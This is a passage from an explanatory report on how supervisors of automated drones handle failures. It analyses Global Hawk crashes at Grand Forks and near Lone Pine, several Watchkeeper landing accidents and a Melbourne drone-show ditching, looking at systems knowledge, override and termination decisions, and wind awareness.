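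Judgement is not in the table because none of the studies tested it directly. The closest test was the Honeywell hold, where a controller told the pilots to expect a 55-minute wait, long enough to put their alternate airport out of reach. None of the pilots intended to wait that long. Some chose a fuel level at which they would leave, then stopped thinking about the decision. Others kept comparing alternates, including a return to Phoenix, where they knew the weather was good. Both approaches appeared among current pilots and among those who had been away, so the habit of weighing options may depend more on the person than on recent flying. However, with eight pilots in each group, the study could easily have missed a decline.

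## Systems knowledge: the Global Hawk crash at Grand Forks in 2021

The airline pilots in the simulator studies were weakest at understanding how their automation works, but they could always disconnect it and fly by hand. Crews of the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large uncrewed US Air Force reconnaissance jet, can't do that. On August 6, 2021, two crews in succession gave a wrong command or acted too late, and the Global Hawk they were controlling crashed in a field in North Dakota. The crews had about 45 minutes to act, and the Air Force mentions no fault in the aircraft in its summary of the accident. They mainly lacked systems knowledge.

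### Commanding an aircraft by keyboard and mouse

The Global Hawk can stay up for more than 30 hours and can weigh more than 32,000 pounds. Its crews fly it by keyboard and mouse instead of stick and rudder, according to Ward's Air Force article *Pilots make long commute to Global Hawk University*. "The airplane flies itself," Major Ed Maraist, who commanded a Global Hawk detachment, told Ward. The better-known Predator and Reaper have a joystick and a throttle, so "you do actually fly it", Klein told Aviation Today (2017).

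In Broadway's *Global Hawk program brings future to the present*, Kurt Carraway, then a squadron commander, said the Global Hawk could take off, fly a planned route and land on its own if the environment was "sterile". It has to share the sky with other aircraft, so the Air Force wanted people at the keyboard who understood airspace rules. It recruited qualified pilots and navigators for this supervisory job and calls everyone who does it a pilot.

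Air Combat Command's current manual, *RQ-4—Operations Procedures* (2026), lists a keyboard, a mouse and two working monitors as the essential equipment at the supervisor's workstation. Planners build the routes, approaches and go-arounds before the flight, and unit leaders approve them. The aircraft lands using one of these stored approaches, and crews may not use the published instrument approaches that other aircraft fly. The contingency logic has numbered cases for lost link, return to base, engine failure and an abandoned take-off. Planners also choose places where a supervisor can deliberately crash the aircraft if it cannot reach a runway, which is the Global Hawk's form of flight termination. The manual is newer than both accidents described below, so it is only a rough guide to how crews worked at the time.

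Two kinds of command matter for the Grand Forks accident. A supervisor can give the aircraft a new route or override one part of its current route, such as the altitude. Boeing's plan for air taxis would give supervisors much the same choice.

The Air Force also splits each flight between two ground stations. One handles take-off and landing, and the other, which may be on a different continent, handles the hours in between. A flight therefore has a landing supervisor and a mission supervisor, who pass control between them.

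### From the frozen workstation to the crash

Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released* (2022) summarises the accident investigation board's findings on the crash. Two news articles, including FlightGlobal's *USAF pins RQ-4B loss on crew error, control logic ignorance*, add details from the board's report.

The aircraft left Grand Forks Air Force Base on August 5 for a 23-hour flight to support an exercise. At 6:16 the next morning, the workstation that the mission supervisor used to command it locked up. The board did not establish why, but it suspected the supervisor's requests for information about the aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone*, the supervisor had asked for several detailed status reports within a minute, and the log shows the lockup at the same time as those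 requests. No written procedure covered making many such requests in quick succession.

The contingency logic then started a preprogrammed return to base. FlightGlobal reported that the aircraft was at 54,000 feet, 19,000 feet higher than originally planned, because of an earlier altitude override. Commands from the frozen workstation were useless, but cutting the link between the ground station and the aircraft would have worked.

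Supervisors normally protect the link, so cutting it goes against their instincts. Air Combat Command's current manual tells them to make every effort to restore a link that fails. But if the workstation freezes while the link is live, the aircraft stays connected to a station from which nobody can command it. Established procedure required the supervisor to cut the link promptly. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the aircraft would then have landed by itself on a stored route. Instead, the supervisor left the link up until after the aircraft had passed the initial approach fix, the point where an approach begins.

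As a result the aircraft did not descend as planned. Air Combat Command's summary doesn't explain how a live link kept it high. Most likely the aircraft went on holding the last altitude it had received, and only a broken link would have released it to follow the stored descent. Either way, it reached the fix in no position to land, and the contingency logic started the missed approach route, a stored path that brings the aircraft round for another attempt. (The magazine has the go-around starting later, when the supervisor finally cut the link. Air Combat Command puts it earlier, and its account is the official one.)

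The summary does not include what the mission supervisor believed during these minutes. A supervisor who hoped to revive the workstation would have had a reason to keep the link, but this is a guess. The locked workstation presumably showed old information or none, so the supervisor had to know without it how soon the aircraft would reach the fix and what would happen there.

The aircraft began to descend on the missed approach route. As it passed the final approach fix, where the last descent to the runway starts, the mission supervisor cut the link. Soon afterwards the landing supervisor, who had an instructor alongside, connected from the other station, but was slow to set up the workstation, which caused further delay. Air Combat Command's current manual requires the outgoing crew to brief the incoming crew fully on any malfunction before a changeover. It is unclear from the summary whether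 the landing supervisor got such a briefing.

A new flight route would have worked at this stage because it would have replaced the missed approach. The landing supervisor instead overrode the altitude, which changed the aircraft's height but left the missed approach running, so the aircraft returned to the final approach fix about 4,000 feet too high. FlightGlobal reported that the landing crew had orders to salvage the flight and continue the mission, which may explain the choice. Extra height is useful for continuing a mission, and a crew that isn't expecting to land has less reason to compare the aircraft's altitude with a landing profile.

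Neither the supervisor nor the instructor noticed the discrepancy. The summary does not describe their screens. With a working connection they could presumably see the aircraft's altitude, but it would have looked ordinary unless they compared it with the height the aircraft should have had at that point on the approach. If the workstation did not show the two figures side by side, the crew had to remember the correct height. The pilots in the Honeywell study who accepted a wrong hold because it looked plausible on the map made a similar mistake.

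According to Air Combat Command's manual, the aircraft can glide 150 nautical miles without an engine. From a cruising altitude of 52,000 feet, that means losing roughly 350 feet per nautical mile, so the aircraft would need more than eleven nautical miles to lose 4,000 feet in a glide. It would descend more steeply with its landing gear down, but anyone who knew the glide range should still have seen that an extra 4,000 feet at the final approach fix was a serious problem.

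The aircraft then crossed the final approach fix for the second time. The manufacturer had programmed only one go-around into its contingency logic, and the aircraft had already used it. Without a new route, it was, in the board's words, "committed to its attempt to land". The supervisor and the instructor did not know this. They could still have broken off the landing by commanding a new flight route, but they didn't. The aircraft could not descend in time, passed over the base and crashed in a farm field 6.8 miles north of the runway. Grand Forks Air Force Base put the time of the crash at about 7 a.m., some 45 minutes after the workstation froze. Nobody was hurt. The aircraft had cost about $64 million.

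### Forgotten, never learned or hard to see

The board president found that the crash was caused by the landing supervisor's incorrect choice of commands and the instructor's failure to give enough help. It was a controlled flight into terrain, in which an aircraft still under control hits the ground. The mission supervisor's departure from procedure contributed significantly, as did the lockup, including the missing procedure on status requests.

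Air Combat Command's summary gives no flying hours, training records or dates of last practice for any of the three people, so it cannot settle whether skill decay played a part. But it is quite specific about what the landing crew did not know. The three main errors seem to have different explanations.

Two people, one of them an instructor, didn't know the single go-around rule. They might both have forgotten it, but it seems likelier that their training never covered it, or covered it only in a lecture. An instructor who doesn't know a rule can't teach it, so such a gap can persist in a squadron for years even if nobody's skills fade.

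Ordinary experience would not have filled this gap in knowledge and might have made it worse. Air Combat Command's manual allows crews to practise planned go-arounds in flight but restricts simulated emergencies to the simulator. A supervisor who practises a go-around sees the aircraft break off the approach, come round and try again, and could naturally conclude that it will do this whenever an approach goes wrong. Only a second failed approach on the same route would show otherwise, and few crews would ever see one. Ward described an early take-off and landing course with 18 simulator sessions and three real flights. Students on such a course would have seen what happens when the go-around logic runs out only if someone had deliberately included it in a simulator session.

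The mission supervisor's late cut is harder to classify. A procedure existed, so the cause was probably not a gap in what the Air Force taught. The supervisor may have forgotten a step that crews rarely need, which would be skill decay, or may have remembered it and hesitated. Skill decay could also explain why the landing supervisor was slow to set up the workstation, and the returning pilots in the Honeywell study were similarly slow. But the sudden handover of an aircraft in trouble could explain the landing supervisor's slowness equally well.

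The unnoticed 4,000 feet may have had more to do with design. The same may be true of the go-around rule, because the aircraft can fly two bad approaches on the same path over the same fix and go around automatically on only one, so its flight path doesn't show which it will do. The altitude override is similarly awkward, because using it feels like taking charge of the aircraft while the stored route continues in the background. Crews of the British Army's Watchkeeper drone have also misunderstood their aircraft's landing logic, so the problem is not limited to Global Hawk crews.

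The board attributed the crash to the people involved and treated the design only as a circumstance, which seems too narrow. If the workstation had shown "no go-around left, command a new route", the landing crew would not have needed to know the rule in advance. A display of the planned height at the fix would probably have prompted someone to query the override. Both changes would probably cost less than a Global Hawk.

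Designers cannot write a message for every situation, and a crew that understood the contingency logic well would cope with situations nobody foresaw. But the supervisor would have to remember a lot, including which stored route is active, what ends it, which parts of it keep running after an override, and whether the aircraft has already used up one of its options. The last of these changes during the flight, so studying the manual beforehand is not enough, and a person or a display has to keep track of it.

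A trainer could test all of this directly by stopping a simulator in the middle of an approach and asking what the aircraft will do if nobody touches the keyboard, then asking again after an altitude override. A supervisor who answered "it will go around" after the override would reveal the gap in knowledge that led to the loss of the aircraft at Grand Forks. A test of whether the supervisor could enter an altitude correctly would miss that gap, because the landing supervisor's altitude command went through but was the wrong command.

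### Thirty-four seconds near Lone Pine

Better systems knowledge would probably have saved the aircraft at Grand Forks. The Air Force had lost another Global Hawk four years earlier, but nothing the operators could have known would have prevented that loss.

On June 21, 2017, a crew from Northrop Grumman, the manufacturer, was moving an RQ-4B from Edwards to Beale, two Air Force bases in California, after a wing repair. The aircraft carried four navigation units, which report its position and attitude (how far it is tilted) to a central computer. Shortly after take-off, the supervisor switched two of them off, following standard procedure. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Global Hawk Accident Investigation Released* describes two on and two off as the normal configuration. About 48 minutes into the flight, one of the remaining two units falsely indicated that the left wing had dropped, and the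 aircraft rolled right to correct it. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, dated August 2018, gives the timing of the events that followed.

| Seconds after the first false reading | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | The aircraft starts rolling right |
| 5.5 | It has rolled about 152 degrees and is nearly upside down |
| 12.3 | It registers a structural load fault |
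| 17 | It regains control of the roll, but its speed is still rising |
| 23.5 | Its speed reaches the most its instruments can show |
| 33.9 | The airframe probably breaks |

To intervene, the supervisor would have had to notice the roll, work out that the aircraft was responding to a false reading, remember that two good units were available, and switch them back on. Two of the Honeywell pilots needed ten to fifteen seconds to realise that a display was off. In that time the Global Hawk had rolled from level flight to nearly inverted and was registering faults. Both ground stations lost their links soon after the speed went off the scale. They received one more packet of data, showing an unusual attitude, rising speed and the maximum rate of descent, before losing the links again. When the mission commander called air traffic control, the controllers had no radar returns from the aircraft.

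The crew had plenty of flying experience, but little of it in the Global Hawk. The mission commander had 7,426 flying hours, only 83 of them in this aircraft. The supervisor at the controls had flown it for 8.2 hours over four flights in the previous 90 days. These figures made skill decay plausible, and an investigator might well have suspected it if the accident had unfolded slowly. The board found no evidence that human factors contributed. That seems right, because a crew that had flown the Global Hawk every day would have had the same few seconds to respond.

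Systems knowledge could have helped before the flight, when somebody wrote the procedure. The computer ranks the four units in a fixed order and, if all four report the same quality of data, uses the first. The supervisor switched off the first and second, so the computer used the third, which was the one that failed. Investigators recovered data from the two disabled units and found that both had been working normally. The board concluded that if they had been on, the aircraft would have used the first and received accurate data. The board therefore counted switching them off as a substantial contributing factor, even though the supervisor had followed the procedure.

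The board's reasoning explains this accident but doesn't prove that leaving all four units on is always safe. Under the same ranking, an undetected error in the first unit would have sent the aircraft the wrong way just as quickly. The more basic fault was that the aircraft did not detect the false data, and neither the board nor later tests could establish why the unit had produced it. The report gives no reason for the two-on, two-off procedure, though there may have been a good one.

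Even so, somebody with good systems knowledge could have asked in advance which unit takes over when the first two are off, and what happens if that one is wrong. The supervisor would have found this hard to raise on the day, since refusing a standard step on a routine delivery flight needs a stronger argument than a hypothetical failure. The people reviewing the procedure had far more time to consider it. Air Combat Command's current manual requires all four navigation units to work before take-off, but that rule stops being binding once the aircraft is airborne, so it doesn't settle how many units a supervisor should leave on in flight.

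At Grand Forks the mission supervisor would have done better to follow the procedure for a frozen workstation, but in the accident near Lone Pine the supervisor followed a procedure that removed the aircraft's best protection. Training supervisors only to carry out procedures would have addressed the first problem but not the second. Supervisors also need enough systems knowledge to question a procedure, and a regular opportunity to do so. They could use that opportunity to raise problems such as the missing guidance on repeated status requests, because the people who use a workstation every day are likely to be the first to notice when it performs poorly.

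## Contingency decisions: landing accidents of the Watchkeeper drone

The landing crew at Grand Forks chose the wrong command because they did not know what their Global Hawk would do next. Even a supervisor who knows what the aircraft will do next has to decide whether to intervene, when, and with which command. Such decisions were critical in three landing accidents of the Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance drone. In two of them, the crew switched off the safety checks on an automatic landing. In the third, the crew cut the engine while the aircraft was climbing away safely.

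By 2019, the Army had wrecked five of the 54 Watchkeepers it bought, each weighing up to half a tonne (Forces News, *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals*). It has since given up the aircraft (Drone Wars, *Watchkeeper drones scrapped*).

### How Watchkeeper lands

*Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), by a panel from Britain's military safety regulator, the Defence Safety Authority, explains the landing system in detail. The supervisor, whom the Army calls a pilot, sits in a ground station beside a payload operator, who works the camera and radar, and a captain sits behind them. The crew controls the aircraft only indirectly. An onboard computer moves the control surfaces and throttle, and a computer on the ground checks the crew's commands against terrain, airspace limits and gliding distance to an emergency landing site.

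The landing phase begins at the connect point, the last waypoint on a stored route. The aircraft lowers its flaps, slows to about 55 knots and descends at three degrees. Seven metres above the runway, it halves its descent angle and lines its nose up with the runway. After touchdown, it moves its tail surfaces to push the nose wheel onto the ground for steering. The wheels have no brakes, so a hook stops the aircraft by catching a cable stretched across the runway.

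The computer must detect touchdown correctly, because pushing the nose down is harmless on the runway but disastrous in the air. Watchkeeper's forerunner, the Hermes 450, used a mechanical switch on its main wheels. Some of those switches failed, and the Army wanted an aircraft that could use rough strips, where damage was more likely. Thales, the manufacturer, therefore replaced the switch with software that infers touchdown from the aircraft's motion.

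The software takes a measure of vertical acceleration, in metres per second squared, and subtracts the rate at which the nose is rising, in degrees per second. It registers a touchdown if the result stays above 7 for a tenth of a second. In a real landing, the impact of the wheels raises the first figure, and the nose drops, which makes the second negative. But a nose dropping at 12 degrees per second adds 12 to the result by itself, so a sharp enough nose-down movement can register as a touchdown at any height.

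To prevent this, the computer normally applies the test only in the last metre above the ground, as measured by two laser altimeters. It also abandons the landing if the aircraft has not settled into its landing roll within 2.8 seconds of the test starting. The inquiry lists this time limit as one of 20 reasons for an automatic abort. Twelve have their own override, which the crew can set before the approach, and a master override covers them all.

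| Command | Effect during a landing | What the crew can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | Sends the aircraft around, if it has passed the connect point and has not begun its landing roll | Try again or command another route |
| Single override | Switches off one automatic reason for an abort | Abort by hand |
| Master override | Switches off all the automatic reasons | Abort by hand |
| Engine cut | Stops the engine and leaves the aircraft gliding | Near the ground, almost nothing |

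The abort and the engine cut have their own physical keys. But two of the overrides, for ground proximity and altitude deviation, were swapped on the real system, so each performed the other's function. The inquiry lists this as a known problem, which crews had to remember.

### WK031: a false touchdown in turbulence

On October 16, 2014, civilian operators were flying Watchkeeper WK031 from West Wales Airport, near Aberporth, partly to stay in practice. Forecasters expected thunderstorms, so the crew planned to finish after 90 minutes. FlightGlobal, quoting the Military Aviation Authority's inquiry, reported that the crew doubted whether the laser altimeters would read correctly over a wet runway. A disagreement about height would make the aircraft abort. The crew selected the override for altitude difference, and then the master override.

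Using the master override was understandable with a storm coming, because an unnecessary go-around would have kept the aircraft in worsening weather. But with the override on, if the computer found a fault in the laser altimeters or a disagreement between them late in the approach, it stopped using both and began testing for touchdown at a height of 20 metres instead of one. The designers had allowed the extra height because the satellite-derived altitude might be slightly wrong.

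WK031 was descending through turbulence when its motion met the computer's test for touchdown 10 to 15 feet (3 to 4.5 metres) above the runway. That was well above the normal one-metre height limit for accepting a touchdown, but well below the widened limit. The computer pushed the nose down as if the wheels were on the runway, and the aircraft dived into the ground. According to the logic printed in the WK006 report, only the master override could widen the limit. Using the altitude-difference override alone would have dealt with the crew's worry about the altimeters and probably saved the aircraft.

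The workstation then showed the crew that WK031 had landed. They were expecting this, and learned of the crash only when somebody reported it on the airport tower's radio frequency. They realised that they had lost the datalink and tried to cut the engine, but this had no effect.

An earlier engine cut would hardly have helped. In the next accident, the aircraft hit the runway about a second and a half after the same nose-down command at 23 feet. WK031 was lower, so its crew presumably had less time. Even a supervisor with a finger on the key could not have recognised the dive, decided what it meant and done anything useful. The decision that mattered came earlier, when the crew set up the approach.

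### WK006: overriding two aborted landings

A year later, on November 2, 2015, an Army crew used the master override in an accident at Boscombe Down in southern England. The Defence Safety Authority's panel studied the accident in enough detail to show what else the crew could have done.

The cloud base was below 100 feet and visibility on the ground was 200 metres. At the connect point, more than 300 feet up, the laser altimeters picked up reflections from cloud just beneath WK006 and gave readings of less than a metre, which started the touchdown test far too early. On the first two approaches the test timed out after 2.8 seconds, the aircraft went around, and the crew saw the caution "land status timeout". The abort protected the aircraft, but the crew had no obvious way of telling what the danger was.

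After the first abort, the crew commanded another landing, hoping the aircraft would rejoin the approach. Instead, it turned towards the start of the landing route, and six seconds later they pressed abort again. After this second abort, they talked to the officer who had authorised the flight, a contractor with 435 hours on Watchkeeper, and selected the master override to make sure the aircraft would land.

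On the third approach, as WK006 pitched down to join the glide path, the computer wrongly registered a touchdown, a bounce and then a completed landing, all above 300 feet. It kept flying the approach normally because the actions that follow a landing do not begin until the aircraft reaches seven metres. At that height, the computer pushed the nose down, and WK006 hit the runway at an angle of 35 degrees.

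The aircraft crashed 58 seconds after it falsely registered a landing at 325 feet. The crew could have aborted for nearly all of that time, because the master override does not disable the abort key and any abort resets the touchdown logic. The message "air jump", which means that the aircraft has bounced off the runway, was a clue that something was wrong, because any height reading would have contradicted it. But it stayed on the display for about two seconds, and a crew that had just switched off automatic aborts was unlikely to look for a reason to abort.

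Holding would have been a better choice before the third approach. WK006 had taken off with 79 kilograms of fuel and had been flying for less than five hours. At the panel's average of six kilograms an hour, it could have flown for about seven more hours before reaching the landing minimum. In a presentation that March, the manufacturer had advised using the master override where another go-around would increase the risk to life. The circumstances do not seem to have met that standard.

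The ground station recording contains no discussion of waiting for a gap in the cloud, and nobody called the Met Office. The captain reported feeling pressure to land within the crew's permitted working hours, but these ran until about 7 p.m. and it was not yet 4. The runway slot ended at 4, but the crew knew they could probably extend it. They also had the impression that air traffic control was becoming agitated, but the panel found nothing in the recordings to support this. Darkness was a better reason to hurry, because sunset was less than an hour away and the ground team that prepared landings had not kept up its required night practice.

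The people who have to order a hold often see it as indecision. Here the pressures to land were mostly soft or imagined, and a supervisor who had set a time to stop and reconsider (such as 4:30, to leave some daylight) would have been more likely to notice that.

### WK050: cutting the engine during a go-around

The third accident, on June 13, 2018, involved the opposite error. WK050 landed at West Wales Airport, but its computer failed to register the landing. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released a redacted version of its report in July of that year, after a freedom of information request. *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth*, a BBC article reposted by UAS Vision, quotes the main findings.

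WK050 touched down beyond its planned point and veered to the right. The computer had not registered a landing as the aircraft neared the end of the runway, so it aborted the attempt. The engine powered up and the aircraft climbed away. The supervisor cut the engine at 40 feet. WK050 glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres past the landing point, less than a mile from a school where pupils were having a sports day.

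The report named the engine cut as the cause of the accident. If the crew had done nothing, it found, WK050 would have completed its go-around, and they could then have commanded another approach. (Forces News has this backwards, with the aircraft completing its go-around if the crew had taken control.)

The manoeuvre was consistent with the landing logic in the WK006 report. If the aircraft aborts before its computer has registered the landing roll, it takes off again and flies to a stored go-around point. If it aborts later, it keeps rolling until the cable stops it. A crew that knew this, and knew that the computer had not registered the landing, could have predicted the climb. This was difficult because WK050 looked to anyone watching as if it had landed.

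UAS Vision's account does not include what the crew thought was happening. The Register's reporter wrote that they "seemingly became confused", but this looks like an inference from the outcome. The passage was copied to a pilots' forum under the title *Pilot error brought down the Armies Watchkeeper*. The crew may have thought that the flight was over and that the surge of power was a runaway engine. Cutting the engine was then the right response to what they believed, and would have been fairly harmless on the runway. Or they may have recognised the go-around but doubted that the aircraft, off to one side and with little runway left, would clear whatever lay ahead. Better knowledge of the landing logic would correct the first mistake, but the second would be a misjudgement of the aircraft's performance and would need different training.

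The account also doesn't give the time the crew had. An aircraft climbing at 500 feet per minute, a plausible rate for a small propeller aircraft, passes 40 feet about five seconds after leaving the ground. If the engine took a few seconds to speed up, the crew had perhaps ten seconds between the first sign of the go-around and the engine cut. Pressing the engine-cut key was a sensible way to stop the aircraft while it was on the ground, but would crash it once it was airborne.

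### Deciding whether to end a flight

Cutting Watchkeeper's engine is a form of flight termination. Before using it, a supervisor has to establish what the aircraft is doing, and in none of the three accidents could the crew rely on the workstation's landing status alone. The display showed that WK031 had landed when it had not, and that WK006 had bounced when it was still above 300 feet. WK050 did land, but its computer failed to detect it.

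These messages all came from the same touchdown test, so a second one adds no evidence. Height, speed, a camera picture and a colleague beside the runway are more useful because they can show that the test is wrong. The panel criticised the WK006 software for accepting the laser readings without comparing them with the height from air pressure or satellites. Given time, a supervisor can make that comparison, and the habit is much the same as the cross-checking that about a third of the 747 pilots skipped. In fog, when nobody can see the runway, the supervisor has fewer independent sources and should be slower to override anything.

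The costs of the two possible mistakes also matter. A false termination destroys an aircraft that would have been fine. A missed termination leaves a dangerous aircraft flying. Suppose that p is the probability that the aircraft is really dangerous, M is the harm if it is and the supervisor does nothing, and F is the harm from ending a flight that was safe. Ignoring any harm that a justified termination does, ending the flight is the better choice when

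p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

If a missed termination would be nine times as bad as a false one, the supervisor should end the flight once the danger is more than 10% likely. If the two would be equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A supervisor can't work this out in five seconds, but the calculation shows which facts they need beforehand. Systems knowledge helps them estimate how likely the danger is, because an engine surge after an unregistered landing is probably a go-around. Airspace awareness helps them judge how bad either error would be, since both depend on who is underneath. For WK050, the harm from a false termination went beyond the loss of a £6 million aircraft, because cutting the engine sent it gliding across a public road.

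The formula leaves out waiting, which is often the best choice. A go-around and a runaway look alike when the engine surges, but within a few seconds an aircraft that is going around will be climbing steadily along its stored route, while a runaway may not be. The extra height also gives a gliding aircraft more choice of where to come down. If the crew of WK050 had waited until 400 feet, they would have known more, and cutting the engine would have done less damage. Waiting is worse when the aircraft is moving towards people or the link is about to fail, because the command may then come too late or not arrive.

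Supervisors can reduce the harm from a wrong decision by first moving the aircraft away from people. In March 2017, the engine speed of Watchkeeper WK043 began to fluctuate just after take-off. Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds* reported that the crew headed out to sea and followed their emergency procedures while error messages appeared. WK043 crashed into Cardigan Bay about 20 minutes into the flight, but a crash or a termination over water was much less likely to hurt anybody than one over land.

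A supervisor who can't steer the aircraft can still influence where it comes down by choosing when to terminate the flight. *Experimental Drone Variant 4J, UAS registration N-A* describes a test flight over Salisbury Plain in December 2025 in which a fixed-wing drone left its permitted area because of a navigation fault, and the crew lost command and control. Their response was close to a good termination. They had strong evidence of danger, since the drone had already crossed its boundary, but they terminated the flight only after confirming that it was over a safe area.

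A termination command may also fail. At Goodwood in southern England in July 2019, the operator of a 95-kilogram prototype lost control during a demonstration and pressed the kill switch, with no effect. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II, loss of control resulting in a fly-away*, by Britain's civil accident investigators, the AAIB, records that the aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. A supervisor therefore needs a next step ready before sending the command, the obvious one being to warn air traffic control. WK031's crew also found that termination depends on a working link, although they pressed the key too late for it to matter.

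Leaving the automation alone would have saved WK050, and WK006 was in no immediate danger while its automatic aborts were still on. But crews sometimes have to intervene. The Global Hawk at Grand Forks needed a new route from its crew and crashed without one. Accident reports also provide little evidence of how often crews intervene usefully, because a timely abort ends with the aircraft on the runway and no inquiry. Before sending a command, the supervisor has to compare it with what the aircraft will do by itself. The question from the simulator exercise, "What happens if nobody touches anything?", is as useful before an engine cut as before a change of altitude.

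### Whether crews should have had to catch these faults

All three accidents began with the same software misreading a touchdown, so they can reasonably be seen as design faults that no crew should have had to catch. The Register took this view of WK006 in its 2016 headline, *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash*. On this view, training crews to correct the errors of a badly designed landing system shifts the blame to them and gives the manufacturer less reason to fix it.

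The WK006 inquiry panel identified three causal factors: the use of laser altimeters at the connect point, cloud at that point, and flawed software logic. The crew's conduct was not among them. The connect point was about 110 metres up, beyond the lasers' effective range of 50 metres, and the panel thought it unreasonable to rely on their readings there in an aircraft meant for all weathers. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’* reports that the safety authority's head then said nobody should consider Watchkeeper an all-weather system any longer. WK006 crashed more than a year after WK031, and the touchdown logic could still register a landing while the aircraft was in the air.

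The Army's procedures also contributed to the accident. Under a published drill for landing in low cloud, the crew were to select an override before the first approach, and the panel found that the existence of this drill made such a landing seem safe and normal. The reference cards and the technical manual gave different versions of the drill, and the documents were inconsistent about when to use overrides. The panel counted the decision to fly in the forecast weather as a contributory factor, but the crew had checked the rules and found nothing that forbade it.

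The captain, an instructor, had flown Watchkeeper for 17 hours in the previous month and the supervisor for 21, so lack of recent flying doesn't explain the choice. The supervisor had finished the conversion course less than three weeks earlier, with 48 hours of live flying and 78 in simulators, and this was the supervisor's first flight since. These hours don't show whether anybody had rehearsed repeated aborts for a reason they could not identify. The two most experienced people involved had a combined 527 hours on Watchkeeper and still allowed the master override, so the gap was probably in what the programme taught, as with the go-around rule on the Global Hawk.

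Morning Star reported that investigators blamed the WK043 crash on a computer failure and named inadequate training as a contributing cause. Janes quoted Lieutenant General Richard Felton, the safety authority's former head, criticising Thales and the Ministry of Defence after two crashes in 2017. He said they had not fully understood how Watchkeeper worked, had made too little use of simulation, and had given crews "a disproportionate level of complexity". If the manufacturer and the ministry did not fully understand the system, it is hard to blame a crew for failing to work it out between two approaches.

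The design explanation therefore accounts well for the final seconds of WK031 and the logic that destroyed WK006, but less well for the decisions that came before. The crew could see, without understanding laser reflections, that WK006 had aborted twice for an unknown reason, that it had hours of fuel, and that the master override would remove protection against faults they had not identified. The better design would have prevented the crash, and so would reluctance to override an unexplained abort.

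WK050 fits the design explanation least well. The software failed to detect the touchdown, but the automatic go-around was already correcting for this when the supervisor stopped the engine. This does not establish that the crew deserves blame. UAS Vision's account gives no figures for their training or recent practice, so they may have forgotten the go-around logic, never learned it, or known it but had too little time to apply it.

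A clear message that the aircraft was going around might have been enough to save WK050. Locking the engine-cut key during an automatic go-around would have saved it, but would also prevent a supervisor from cutting the engine of an aircraft climbing towards people. No display can determine in advance which of these situations a supervisor will face, so while the key remains available, the supervisor must know when not to press it.

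## Airspace and weather awareness: a drone show in Melbourne and a crane in Arizona

A supervisor can know exactly what an aircraft is doing but too little about the air around it. In two civil accidents, aircraft that flew themselves followed their planned routes into hazards. Drones at a light show in Melbourne flew into strong wind in July 2023, and aircraft on a parcel delivery route in Arizona flew into a construction crane in October 2025. Nobody had a view from the aircraft, so supervisors had to rely on displays, instruments and people watching from the ground to know what was happening in the airspace.

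### A wind reading from the wrong height

On the evening of July 14, 2023, a crew of two launched 500 small drones from a wharf at Docklands, Melbourne, to draw pictures in lights above the harbour. The wind overpowered the drones, and 427 ended up in the water. *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the final report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), draws on a recording of the crew's screen and voices.

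Each drone flew its own series of timed waypoints, as little as 1.5 metres from its neighbours, with no sensors for avoiding them. The supervisor (the remote pilot in command) could send commands to one drone or to the whole swarm. The two-person crew also had a hand controller that could fly a drone directly, but they couldn't have flown all 500 drones by hand.

The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 metres per second, or 15.6 knots. On the wharf the crew measured 14 knots at 5:50 p.m., 11 and 12 over the next few minutes, and 14 again at 6:17. They took no more readings before the launch at 6:30. The operator's checklist called for a reading every five minutes in the last half-hour, but only "if the pilot has capacity".

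The last reading, 14 knots, was below the manufacturer's limit, but it was a reason to stop by either of the figures the crew had been using. At 5:54 the supervisor had given the drones' threshold as 24 to 25 kilometres per hour, or about 13 knots. The copilot had dismissed a 12-knot reading because "it's the 14 that we are worried about", perhaps remembering the 14-knot limit in the first version of the operator's wind plan. A newer version, then five weeks old, had raised that limit to 15.3 knots.

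The crew also recorded a gust of 29, but the ATSB's report gives the unit as knots in one place and kilometres per hour in another. A gust of 29 kilometres per hour would have only just reached the manufacturer's limit, while 29 knots would have been nearly double that limit.

All these readings came from ground level, and wind usually strengthens with height. A common engineering rule for open ground takes wind speed to grow with the seventh root of height. If a meter held at two metres shows 7 metres per second, the wind reaches 8 at a height of

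2 × (8 ÷ 7)⁷ ≈ 5 metres,

and nearly 13 at 126 metres, the top of the planned show. The rule is rough beside a harbour with tall buildings, and the drones in fact met 18.5 metres per second. Even so, it suggests that the swarm would pass its limit almost as soon as it left the ground.

The supervisor was right to worry about the wind but did not do the calculation. At 6:17 the supervisor asked what the wind was like at show height, and the copilot answered that they only had to get the show off the ground and over the dock. Both expected the wind to ease. The forecast for Essendon Airport, six nautical miles away, showed it easing only from 10 p.m., though the crew had also looked at two weather apps.

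They could have settled the question by sending up one test drone, which the newer version of the wind plan allowed at the supervisor's discretion. The wind plan was attached to the event plan, which the supervisor had prepared and the copilot had approved, but both told the ATSB they did not know it was attached. The checklists they used did not mention a test drone.

### Forty-six seconds over the launch site

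The drones were to climb into ten layers above the wharf, pause, and then move out over the water. This plan gave the supervisor a short period when the drones were in the wind but not yet over the harbour.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6:30:15 | The supervisor commands the launch, which starts a ten-second countdown |
| 6:30:25 | The control station shows a wind of 8 metres per second, the limit |
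| 6:30:35 | It shows 9.9 |
| 6:30:36 | The supervisor notices drones circling instead of hovering |
| 6:30:42 | The copilot reports more than 50 position errors |
| 6:31:05 | The supervisor warns people nearby that drones might fall on them |
| 6:31:11 | The swarm starts moving towards the show area |
| 6:31:36 | The copilot suggests pausing the show |
| 6:31:43 | The supervisor commands a hold but has not selected any drones |
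| 6:31:48 | A second hold command gets through |
| 6:32:30 to 6:32:50 | The station loses contact with almost 400 drones |

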